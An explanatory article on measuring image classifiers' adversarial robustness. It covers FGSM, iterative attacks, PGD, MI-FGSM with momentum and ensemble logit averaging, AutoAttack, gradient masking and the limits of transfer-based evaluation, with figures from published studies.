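# AutoAttack and momentum iterative FGSM: what each measures and how they are used to evaluate adversarial robustness

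## What it means to measure adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a common example, in which GoogLeNet, a neural network for classifying photographs, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. Changing the pixel values by an amount too small to see made the network label it "gibbon" with high confidence.

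The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input changed within a stated limit so that the model misclassifies it. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such inputs, and people usually measure robustness by running attacks and counting the inputs the model still classifies correctly. Two of the standard tools are AutoAttack and the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced MI-FGSM, which testers mostly use to build adversarial images on one model and try them on another. Both grew out of a simpler attack, and their results are easy to misread without a few definitions.

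### From pixels to a loss

To a classifier, an image x is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network turns them into one score per class. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for K classes, are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is

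$$J(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If an attacker can shift the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the probability of the correct class drops to about 0.4, the loss rises to 0.90, and the prediction changes to the second class. The attacker raises the loss by changing the image's pixels, while the network's weights, which training adjusted to lower the loss, stay fixed.

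The loss is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is misclassification. With ten classes, a model can classify an input correctly at a loss of 1.2, when the correct class has probability 0.30 and every other class has less. It can also misclassify an input at a loss of only 0.8, when the correct class has probability 0.45 and another class has 0.55.

### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure can't be interpreted without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals.

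Evaluations usually limit an attacker's capabilities by capping the size of the change, measured with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Suppose an image has four pixels. One attacker changes all four by 0.03, up or down, and another changes only the third, by 0.06. Both changes have an L2 norm of 0.06, but the L∞ norm is 0.03 for the first and 0.06 for the second. An L∞ limit of 0.05 allows only the first change.

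The difference is larger on real images. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use for the same dataset. That L2 limit, however, would let an attacker change a single value by half its full range.

The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and its value depends on the pixel scale. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most code divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314) on the [0,1] scale is therefore 8 brightness levels out of 255. Croce and Hein test most of their CIFAR-10 models at that L∞ budget and use 4/255 (0.0157) for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. A budget of 16/255 (0.0627)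 is about the largest that attackers still call small. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) stopped there in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

Papers write these budgets inconsistently. "ε = 8" and "ε = 8/255" can be the same limit on different scales. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses 0.031, which it equates with 8/256. This is slightly less than 8/255, and the difference can matter because 0.031 is 7.9 brightness levels, so an attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image file can change each value by at most 7 levels instead of 8. Larger scaling errors invalidate the test. Code written for pixels in [0,1] imposes no limit if given ε = 8, and code written for pixels in [0,255] allows a change of only three hundredths of one level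 if given 8/255.

A white-box attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks this access. Some black-box attackers send inputs to the target and work from its outputs. Others run a transfer attack, in which they build adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model they control, and hope the target makes the same mistakes. Definitions of "black-box" vary. The glossary in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only observe the target's outputs, yet a pure transfer attacker may never observe them before the attack.

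The two black-box approaches can also be combined. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used 800 queries to a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by Amazon to train an imitation of it. Amazon's model then misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial images built on the imitation, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on the [0,1] scale. That budget is much larger than is usual for colour photographs, but digits are nearly black and white and people can still read them.

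Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule they borrow from cryptography, where only the key is secret. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not vice versa.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. The distinction matters on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse two breeds of sled dog. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the class the model considered least likely. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so succeeding at one is more impressive. Defenders should report results against untargeted attacks, which are harder to defend against.

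### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues follows from pretending that the loss is a straight line. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so that $g_i$ says how fast the loss rises as value i increases. For a small change δ,

$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x,y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum as large as possible while keeping every $\delta_i$ between −ε and ε. Each term involves only its own pixel value, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time: go up by the full ε where the gradient is positive and down by the full ε where it is negative. That gives

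$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),$$

and a predicted rise in loss of $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. With gradients of 0.5, −2.0, 0.1 and −0.4 on the four-pixel image and ε = 0.03, the changes are +0.03, −0.03, +0.03 and −0.03, and the predicted rise is 0.09. The third pixel barely matters but moves as far as the second, because the L∞ limit charges nothing extra for it. Under an L2 limit the best step is instead $\epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, which spends most of the budget on the steepest pixels.

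The sum also explains why tiny changes do so much damage. If the average size of a gradient entry is m and there are n entries, the predicted rise is εmn, which grows with the number of pixel values even though no pixel moves any further. In logistic regression the score is exactly linear, so FGSM finds the worst possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the [0,1] scale.

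### Many steps: I-FGSM and PGD

Deep networks are not linear, and the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss a few brightness levels away. The obvious fix is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method, now usually called iterative FGSM or I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \,\}.$$

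Here α is the step size. Clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid range, so if ε is 8 levels, a value that starts at 250 must end between 242 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one level, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten when ε is 8.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, looks almost the same:

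$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big( x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \big).$$

The starting offset u is random, with each entry between −ε and ε. The projection Π replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ limit this is the same as the clipping in I-FGSM, and for an L2 limit it shrinks the change to length ε. The random start is therefore the only difference in principle between the two attacks, and Carlini and colleagues warn that running both adds little to an evaluation.

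Step size differs by convention, but it affects how far an attack can move each pixel value. Dong and colleagues describe I-FGSM with α = ε/T for T steps. This keeps the image inside the L∞ region, but a pixel value reaches the edge only if every step pushes it the same way. Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2 pixel levels inside a budget of 8. Those steps add up to 14 levels, enough to reach the edge, move along it and correct an early mistake.

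### A failed attack proves very little

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks and then measured it several ways, always with an L∞ budget of 8 levels out of 255:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, built on a separately trained copy | 67.0% |
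| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The network did not become less robust between the second row and the last. Only the search improved.

If an attack finds a misclassified image within the budget, an adversarial example exists for that input, but one may also exist when the attack finds nothing. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8 whole levels in either direction, there are roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate images, and twenty steps of PGD try about twenty of them. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those test inputs, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound.

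*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato et al., 2018) formalizes this. The true adversarial risk is the average, over test inputs, of the highest loss anywhere in the allowed region. An evaluation averages the loss at the one point the attack returned for each input, which can never be higher. Ordinary test error is too high or too low only by chance, but an attack-based estimate is biased towards making the model look more robust than it is, and testing on more images does not remove that bias.

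The size of the error varies in practice. Mądry and colleagues had reason to think theirs was small, because they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that more PGD runs would not have found much stronger attacks on those networks, but weaker evidence about other kinds of search or other networks. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, scored 75% on CIFAR-10 under its original style of evaluation, and Uesato and colleagues reduced that to below 10% with the same perturbation budget. Both figures are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the first was so loose that it was nearly useless.

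A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists around a given input. Such proofs are available for some specially trained networks, but not for most models. Croce and Hein report one such network on MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3 on the [0,1] scale. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points.

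### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is one cause of misleadingly high robustness scores. Papernot and colleagues used the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Adversarial examples still exist, but an attacker who follows the gradient cannot find them.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network sees it, and the network errs whenever a certain pixel reads 0.6. The original value is 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, so the answer is correct. The loss is a step function of that pixel, and it is flat around 0.52. The gradient there is zero, so its sign is also zero and FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged. Yet with a budget of 8/255, an attacker could raise the pixel to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6 and causes an error. The attacker could find this error by trying 0.551 directly, or by removing the rounding, following the gradient of the resulting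 smooth loss, and testing the result on the real model.

Gradient masking can occur without a flat loss and without the designer intending it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined an ImageNet network whose training had included images from a single-step attack. A white-box single-step attack with an L∞ budget of 16/256 produced an error rate of 26.6%, while the same kind of attack transferred from a different network produced 36.3%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the network's gradients were unreliable. They were larger on average than those of an ordinarily trained network, but the loss curved so sharply close to each image that its slope there was a poor guide to where the loss was high further out.

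Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences with claimed white-box robustness from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

White-box evaluations tend to report robust accuracy, and transfer studies tend to report attack success rate: the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, usually counting only inputs the model got right to begin with. If C is the accuracy on clean images, S the success rate on correctly classified ones and R the robust accuracy, then

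$$R = C \times (1 - S), \qquad S = 1 - R/C .$$

If an attack makes a model with 80% clean accuracy lose 40% of its correct answers, the model's accuracy under attack is 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%. The network in the table above fell from 87.3% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so the attack's success rate was (87.3 − 45.8) / 87.3, or about 47.5%.

The conversion assumes that inputs the model already misclassifies still count as errors under attack, which is fair because the attacker can leave them unchanged. It also assumes that S excludes these inputs. Some authors instead count every misclassified image as a success, which gives the 80% model a success rate of 52% under the same attack. Targeted success rates cannot be converted, because an attack that misses its target class may still have caused a misclassification.

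Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank models differently. Suppose a second model has 95% clean accuracy and loses 48% of its correct answers under attack. Its attack success rate of 48% is worse than the first model's 40%, but its robust accuracy of 49.4% is slightly better than the first model's 48%.

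## How MI-FGSM works and what its first tests found

MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum. I-FGSM follows only the gradient at the current image, while MI-FGSM adds that gradient to a running total of the earlier ones and steps in the direction of the total. Dong and colleagues took the idea from optimisation, where momentum has long been used to speed up gradient descent and carry it past small bumps. They wanted the attack to transfer better, because I-FGSM fooled its surrogate model almost every time but usually fooled other models less often than one-step FGSM did.

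### The algorithm

The attack takes an image x with true label y, a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ. It starts from the unchanged image, $x_0 = x$, with an empty total, $g_0 = 0$, and a step size of $\alpha = \epsilon / T$. Then it repeats two updates T times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

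The result is $x_T$. As with I-FGSM, this step size keeps the image within the budget without clipping, but pixel values can still fall outside the range from black to white. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives a version that also clips every value to [0,1], and any real implementation needs this clipping.

The L1 norm in the first update is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dong and colleagues divide by it because they noticed that the size of the gradient varies a lot between steps. Cross-entropy loss makes this variation hard to avoid, because its derivative with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$. This is −0.01 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and −0.99 once the attack has reduced that probability to 0.01. Later gradients could therefore be a hundred times larger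 than early ones and dominate the accumulated sum. After the division, every gradient has an L1 norm of 1. Dong and colleagues note that other norms would work too. I-FGSM doesn't need this step, because taking the sign already discards the gradient's size.

A gradient from $k$ steps ago has weight $\mu^k$ in the current total, where $\mu$ is the decay factor. With $\mu = 0$, only the newest gradient counts, and MI-FGSM is the same as I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$, the total is the unweighted sum of all normalised gradients so far. With a single step, the attack is FGSM, whatever the value of $\mu$.

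For example, if an image has two pixels, ε is 16 levels out of 255 and T = 10, each step moves a pixel by 1.6 levels. If the first gradient is (3, −1), its L1 norm is 4, so it normalises to (0.75, −0.25), and both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM raise pixel one by 1.6 and lower pixel two by 1.6. If the next gradient is (−0.2, −0.6), it normalises to (−0.25, −0.75). I-FGSM follows the signs of this gradient and returns pixel one to its original value. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM adds the two normalised gradients to get (0.5, −1.0), so it raises pixel one again, to 3.2 levels above the original.

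Momentum only delays the reversal. If the gradient stayed at (−0.2, −0.6), the total for pixel one would reach zero at step four and turn negative at step five. Without normalisation, the total would start at 3 and lose only 0.2 per step. It would still be positive at step ten, so one large early gradient would have set the direction of pixel one's change for the whole attack.

The version for an L2 budget, which Dong and colleagues call MI-FGM, keeps the first update and replaces the sign in the second:

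$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_2}.$$

Each step now has length α, so T steps can't add up to more than ε. In the example, the second step would move pixel two twice as far as pixel one, because the total is (0.5, −1.0). A targeted attack computes the gradient from the loss for the desired wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, because the attacker wants to lower that loss.

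### One surrogate, several targets

Dong and colleagues tested the attack in 2017 on seven ImageNet networks. Four were trained normally: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. The other three used Tramèr and colleagues' defence, ensemble adversarial training, and were much more resistant to adversarial images made on other networks. The attacks started from 1,000 validation images that all seven networks classified correctly. The L∞ budget was 16 levels out of 255, both iterative attacks took ten steps, and the decay factor μ was 1.

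Every network starts at 100% accuracy on these images, so the success rate here is 100% minus the robust accuracy. The images are probably easier than average, because seven networks all classify them correctly, and the rates shouldn't be applied to a full test set.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the attacks had these success rates on the ordinarily trained networks:

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
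|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The four ordinary networks form twelve pairs of surrogate and target. MI-FGSM had the highest success rate in all twelve, between 1.8 and 3 times that of I-FGSM. FGSM beat I-FGSM in ten of them. Success also depended a good deal on the surrogate. MI-FGSM succeeded on 48.0% of images with Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception-ResNet v2 as the target, but on 69.8% with the roles reversed.

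Momentum made no real difference on the surrogate itself. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both had success rates above 98%, never more than 0.1 percentage points apart. An undefended network is so easy to attack in the white-box setting that both methods almost always succeed, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer MI-FGSM for white-box testing.

MI-FGSM also outperformed I-FGSM in newer tests. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) used a 34-layer ResNet as the surrogate and halved the budget to 8/255. Against Inception v3, I-FGSM succeeded on 20.6% of images and MI-FGSM on 36.8%. AutoAttack, which is built for white-box testing, succeeded on only 20.7% when they transferred its images the same way.

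MI-FGSM had only a small lead over FGSM in a later benchmark. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, mostly from a 50-layer ResNet, with untargeted attacks limited to a perturbation of 16/255 and ten steps. Against VGG-16, an older convolutional network, FGSM succeeded 54.6% of the time, I-FGSM 36.5% and MI-FGSM 57.9%. Against ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the success rates were 11.9%, 7.5% and 14.5%. MI-FGSM is now mainly a starting point for other methods, and many of the attacks in the benchmark add to it. The strongest gradient-based attack, MEF, searches for broad regions of high loss instead of sharp peaks and reached 95.3% on VGG-16 and 68.4% on ViT.

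### The decay factor, the number of steps and the budget

Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The success rate on the other networks rose to a peak near μ = 1 and then fell. This shape is less surprising given that MI-FGSM at μ = 1 lies between two attacks that both transferred worse in this test. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM. At a very large μ the first gradient outweighs all the later ones, so every step goes in the same direction and the attack becomes FGSM split into small steps. Even at μ = 2, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the running total at the tenth step, while the nine later gradients have a combined weight of 511.

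Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the sweep with VGG-16 as the surrogate and several attacks that use momentum. They found a similar peak, with values of 1.0 or 1.2 working best.

The effect of the number of steps is harder to interpret. When Dong and colleagues raised it from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They took the fall as a sign that with more steps, I-FGSM overfits the image to the quirks of the surrogate model. But with α = ε/T, the steps also get smaller as their number rises, so the fall may not be due to the number alone.

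Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, tested the effects of step size and number of steps separately. With the step size fixed, I-FGSM transferred better as they added steps, and eventually overtook FGSM. With the number of steps fixed, larger steps improved transfer, especially when there were few steps. They concluded that I-FGSM transfers badly in the usual setup because it stops too early, which is nearly the opposite of the overfitting account. These results suggest that the usual ten steps of ε/10 put I-FGSM at a disadvantage.

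In Zhang, Yao and Wang's tests, I-FGSM had an average success rate of 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6% at the default ten steps. With each attack at its best settings, the rates were 51.6% and 56.7%, so the gap shrank from 19.5 percentage points to 5.1. I-FGSM's best setting was probably close to a single step, since its transfer got worse as the steps became smaller and more numerous. With so few steps, it is hardly an iterative attack and loses much of its strength against the surrogate. MI-FGSM is at least much less sensitive to the settings.

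Dong and colleagues also varied the budget ε from 1 to 40 levels, keeping the step size fixed at one level. Against the 152-layer ResNet, the success rates of all three attacks rose roughly linearly with ε. MI-FGSM's rose fastest, so it needs a smaller budget than the others to reach a given success rate. On the surrogate, FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets, where its single gradient is unreliable.

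### Why momentum might help

Dong and colleagues explain the effect of momentum mainly by the shape of the loss. Adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar decision boundaries around an image, but the boundaries are not identical. Near the image there may be small regions where one network makes a mistake and the others don't. These regions are local maxima in the surrogate's loss, and an attack that always follows the current gradient can get stuck in one. Momentum would keep the attack moving in a steadier direction and carry it past these maxima.

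Their evidence is the cosine similarity between successive updates, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaged over 1,000 images on Inception v3, the similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM.

This shows that MI-FGSM's direction is steadier, which is expected because consecutive updates overlap by construction. With μ = 1, the total at step ten includes all nine gradients from the total at step nine. The measurement doesn't show that I-FGSM was stuck in a poor local maximum, that the maximum was specific to Inception v3, or that MI-FGSM escaped one.

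The same measurement also fits a rival explanation, which Dong and colleagues offer in a single sentence. Steadier directions give the perturbation a larger L2 norm, and larger changes may transfer better. If two updates consist only of plus and minus signs, and a fraction f of the pixels change sign between them, their cosine similarity is 1 − 2f. High similarity therefore means few reversals, and a pixel that seldom reverses ends up further from where it started. If the two gradients in the two-pixel example kept alternating for all ten steps, I-FGSM would move pixel one up and down five times and leave it unchanged. MI-FGSM's total for that pixel would never drop below 0.5, so the pixel would go up at every step and finish 16 levels higher. I-FGSM would therefore change only one of the two pixels, while MI-FGSM would change both within the same L∞ budget.

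Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested this second idea directly in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*. They measured the root mean square change per pixel value, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. It was typically about 7 for PGD and about 12 for PGD with momentum under an L∞ budget of 16 levels. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full 16 levels, so its root mean square change is close to the maximum of 16.

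They then compared seven optimisation methods on four surrogates and nine targets. The methods that made larger changes generally transferred better, and adding a loss term that rewarded larger changes improved transfer every time. When they stopped each attack at a root mean square change of 15, almost all the methods transferred equally well. When they instead ran every attack until the surrogate's loss reached the same value, the momentum methods made the smallest changes and transferred worst, below plain gradient descent. These methods seem to have used the accumulated gradient itself, without MI-FGSM's sign step, so the result may not apply directly to MI-FGSM.

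Still, perturbation size can't fully explain transfer, as Dong and colleagues' results show. FGSM makes the largest change the L∞ budget allows, yet from Inception v3 to Inception v4 it succeeded on 28.2% of images, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Their L2 experiment is clearer evidence, because the one-step attack uses the full L2 budget by design and the momentum attack can't exceed it. On the same pair of networks, the one-step attack scored 41.0% and the momentum attack 67.6%. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found a strong correlation between L2 norm and transfer, but noted that I-FGSM could never overtake FGSM if only the norm mattered.

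MI-FGSM probably beats I-FGSM largely because it changes the image more, and probably beats FGSM because it changes the image in a better direction. Combining gradients from several points may well give a direction that depends less on the details of one network's loss. Results from later attacks support this. Wang and colleagues found that sampling gradients from several points around the current image tends to improve transfer further. One such addition to MI-FGSM, variance tuning, raised its success rate on VGG-16 from 57.9% to 70.8%.

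People can see the extra change more easily, and the L∞ budget doesn't measure this visibility. Tao and colleagues measured how far each attack shifted the statistics of the images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, where a lower score means a smaller shift. At the same budget, I-FGSM scored 11.7 and MI-FGSM scored 30.3.

Another criticism of MI-FGSM concerns its sign step. Because the step size is fixed, the attack can't settle on a maximum that lies between two steps, and it can jump back and forth across it. Tao and colleagues and *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) both attribute MI-FGSM's failure to converge to the sign step, and both replace it with a scaling that adapts to each pixel. The benefit for transfer appears to be small, as Tao and colleagues' replacement raised success on Inception v3 from 36.8% to 38.4%. The step size also depends on T, so a tester who wants twenty steps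 instead of ten has to start again. Auto-PGD, the main gradient attack in AutoAttack, also uses momentum but adjusts its step size as it runs.

The convergence proofs for the repair assume that the loss is concave, or shaped like a single dome, within the small region the attacker can reach. A concave loss has no poor local maxima, so for any image where the assumption holds, momentum can't work by helping the attack escape them, as the original explanation claims.

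### Attacking several models at once

An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. Dong and colleagues compare crafting such an image to training a model. The image corresponds to the model, the surrogate networks to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data. By this analogy, adding surrogates should improve transfer, as adding training data improves performance on new data.

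Their preferred method averages the logits. If surrogate k has logits $l_k(x)$ and weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1, the attack computes

$$l(x) = \sum_k w_k \, l_k(x),$$

applies softmax and cross-entropy once to the result, and runs MI-FGSM on that loss. The alternatives are to average the predicted probabilities, or to compute a separate loss for each surrogate and average those.

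These sound almost interchangeable, but they divide the attacker's effort very differently. Suppose there are two surrogates, two classes and equal weights. Surrogate A is still right, with the correct logit 4 above the other. Surrogate B is already fooled, with the correct logit 2 below. The attacker would like to work on A. The slope of the combined loss with respect to each surrogate's lead for the correct class shows where the effort goes:

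| What is averaged | Pull on A (still right) | Pull on B (already fooled) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Probabilities | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| Losses | 0.009 | 0.440 |

Cross-entropy has a very small slope when a model is confident and correct. If each surrogate has its own loss, the one furthest from being fooled therefore contributes almost nothing, and B has about 49 times the influence of A. Averaging the probabilities reduces that ratio to about six. Averaging the logits removes the imbalance because both surrogates then share one softmax, although a surrogate whose logits run on a larger scale would still dominate the average. Dong and colleagues give a less precise reason, which is that logits keep more of the fine detail in each model's output.

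To compare the three methods, they attacked three of the four ordinary networks together and tested on the fourth, with the same budget and ten steps. MI-FGSM had these success rates on the network left out:

| Network left out | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
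| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Averaging logits also had the highest success rate on the left-out network with FGSM and I-FGSM, so it was best in all twelve comparisons. Its margins were modest compared with the gain from using several surrogates instead of one. Against Inception v3, MI-FGSM had a success rate of 69.8% with the best single surrogate and 87.9% with three. For the other three targets, the gain was between 19 and 22 percentage points. Even I-FGSM, which has no momentum, reached 72.1% on Inception v3 with three surrogates.

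Using several surrogates also helps against unfamiliar model designs, though less reliably. Wang and colleagues' basic ensemble attack, run on four convolutional networks, succeeded on 65.3% of images against a transformer called Swin, compared with 28.1% for MI-FGSM on a single ResNet. Against ViT, the success rate rose only from 14.5% to 32.2%.

Targeted attacks transferred poorly, even when Dong and colleagues tripled the perturbation budget to 48 levels, a plainly visible change, and attacked six networks at once for twenty steps. MI-FGSM made the attacked networks predict the chosen class on more than 99% of images, but its success rate was only 11% to 18% on a normally trained network left out of the attack. The rate for I-FGSM on such a network was 3% to 9%.

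### The NIPS 2017 competition

Dong's team entered the method in a competition that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. The competition had tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran the final attacks against the final defences on 5,000 secret images. They chose the L∞ budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The attacks could not query the defences and had 500 seconds to process every 100 images.

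The team won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack scored 0.782 out of 1, roughly the share of image and defence pairs it fooled. The runner-up scored 0.777, third place 0.774, and the best baseline, FGSM, 0.346. The winning entry ran ten steps of MI-FGSM with μ = 1 on the averaged logits of eight networks, so its score doesn't show how much momentum and the large ensemble each contributed.

An average over many defences also hides weak results against the hardest ones. The winning attack fooled its most resistant defence on only 13.6% of images, while the runner-up's worst result was 34.1%. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) later rebuilt the top defences and the official baselines, and the winning attack had an average success rate of 66.4% against them. Adding random changes to the input before each gradient computation raised that to 73.0%.

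The targeted entry scored 0.402, compared with 0.369 for second place and 0.200 for the best baseline. The team modified MI-FGSM by dividing each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, and by rounding the accumulated gradient to a whole number between −2 and 2 instead of taking its sign. An iteration could therefore leave a pixel unchanged or move it by a double step.

That score is also weak evidence of transfer. According to Kurakin and colleagues' report on the competition, the team saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it aimed at several widely used networks instead. This works when a defender has built on one of those networks, because the attack is then close to white-box. The untargeted entry had some of the same advantage, since its eight networks included the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, which the organisers had also supplied as a baseline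 defence.

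## What a transfer test says about the target model

A transfer success rate measures how often a target misclassifies images that an attacker built on particular surrogates, at one budget ε and with one way of feeding images to each network. As with any attack, a failure is much weaker evidence of robustness than a success is of vulnerability. A transfer attack may fail simply because the surrogate's gradients did not lead to the target's adversarial examples.

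A low rate can therefore mean a robust target or a poor surrogate. The original MI-FGSM tests already show how much the surrogate matters.

### One target, many success rates

Dong and colleagues also attacked the three networks that Tramèr and colleagues had hardened with ensemble adversarial training. These networks had trained on adversarial images built on other networks as well as on their own, so their training prepared them for transfer attacks in particular. The most resistant was a hardened version of Inception-ResNet v2. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, MI-FGSM had these success rates against it:

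| Surrogate | Steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 10 | 7.8% |
| Inception v4 | 10 | 9.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 12.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary training | 10 | 15.7% |
| Six networks together | 20 | 23.3% |

The target's accuracy under attack is 92.2% by the first row and 76.7% by the last, although its weights were the same throughout.

The last row changes the number of steps as well as the surrogates, so the extra networks may not explain all of the increase. But the four single-surrogate runs had identical settings, and the best succeeded twice as often as the worst. The best surrogate has the same architecture as the target, which probably helped. The six surrogates in the last row also included the other two hardened networks, so the attacker had working examples of the defence. When each of those two was the target instead, attacks built on the other six networks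 succeeded on 37.6% and 40.3% of images, again with 20 steps. Attacks built on Inception v3 alone, with 10 steps, succeeded on 15.1% and 15.2%.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, reran the single-surrogate test and found a similar spread. MI-FGSM's success rate on the hardened Inception-ResNet v2 ranged from 6.5% with Inception v3 as the surrogate to 16.7% with the ordinary Inception-ResNet v2.

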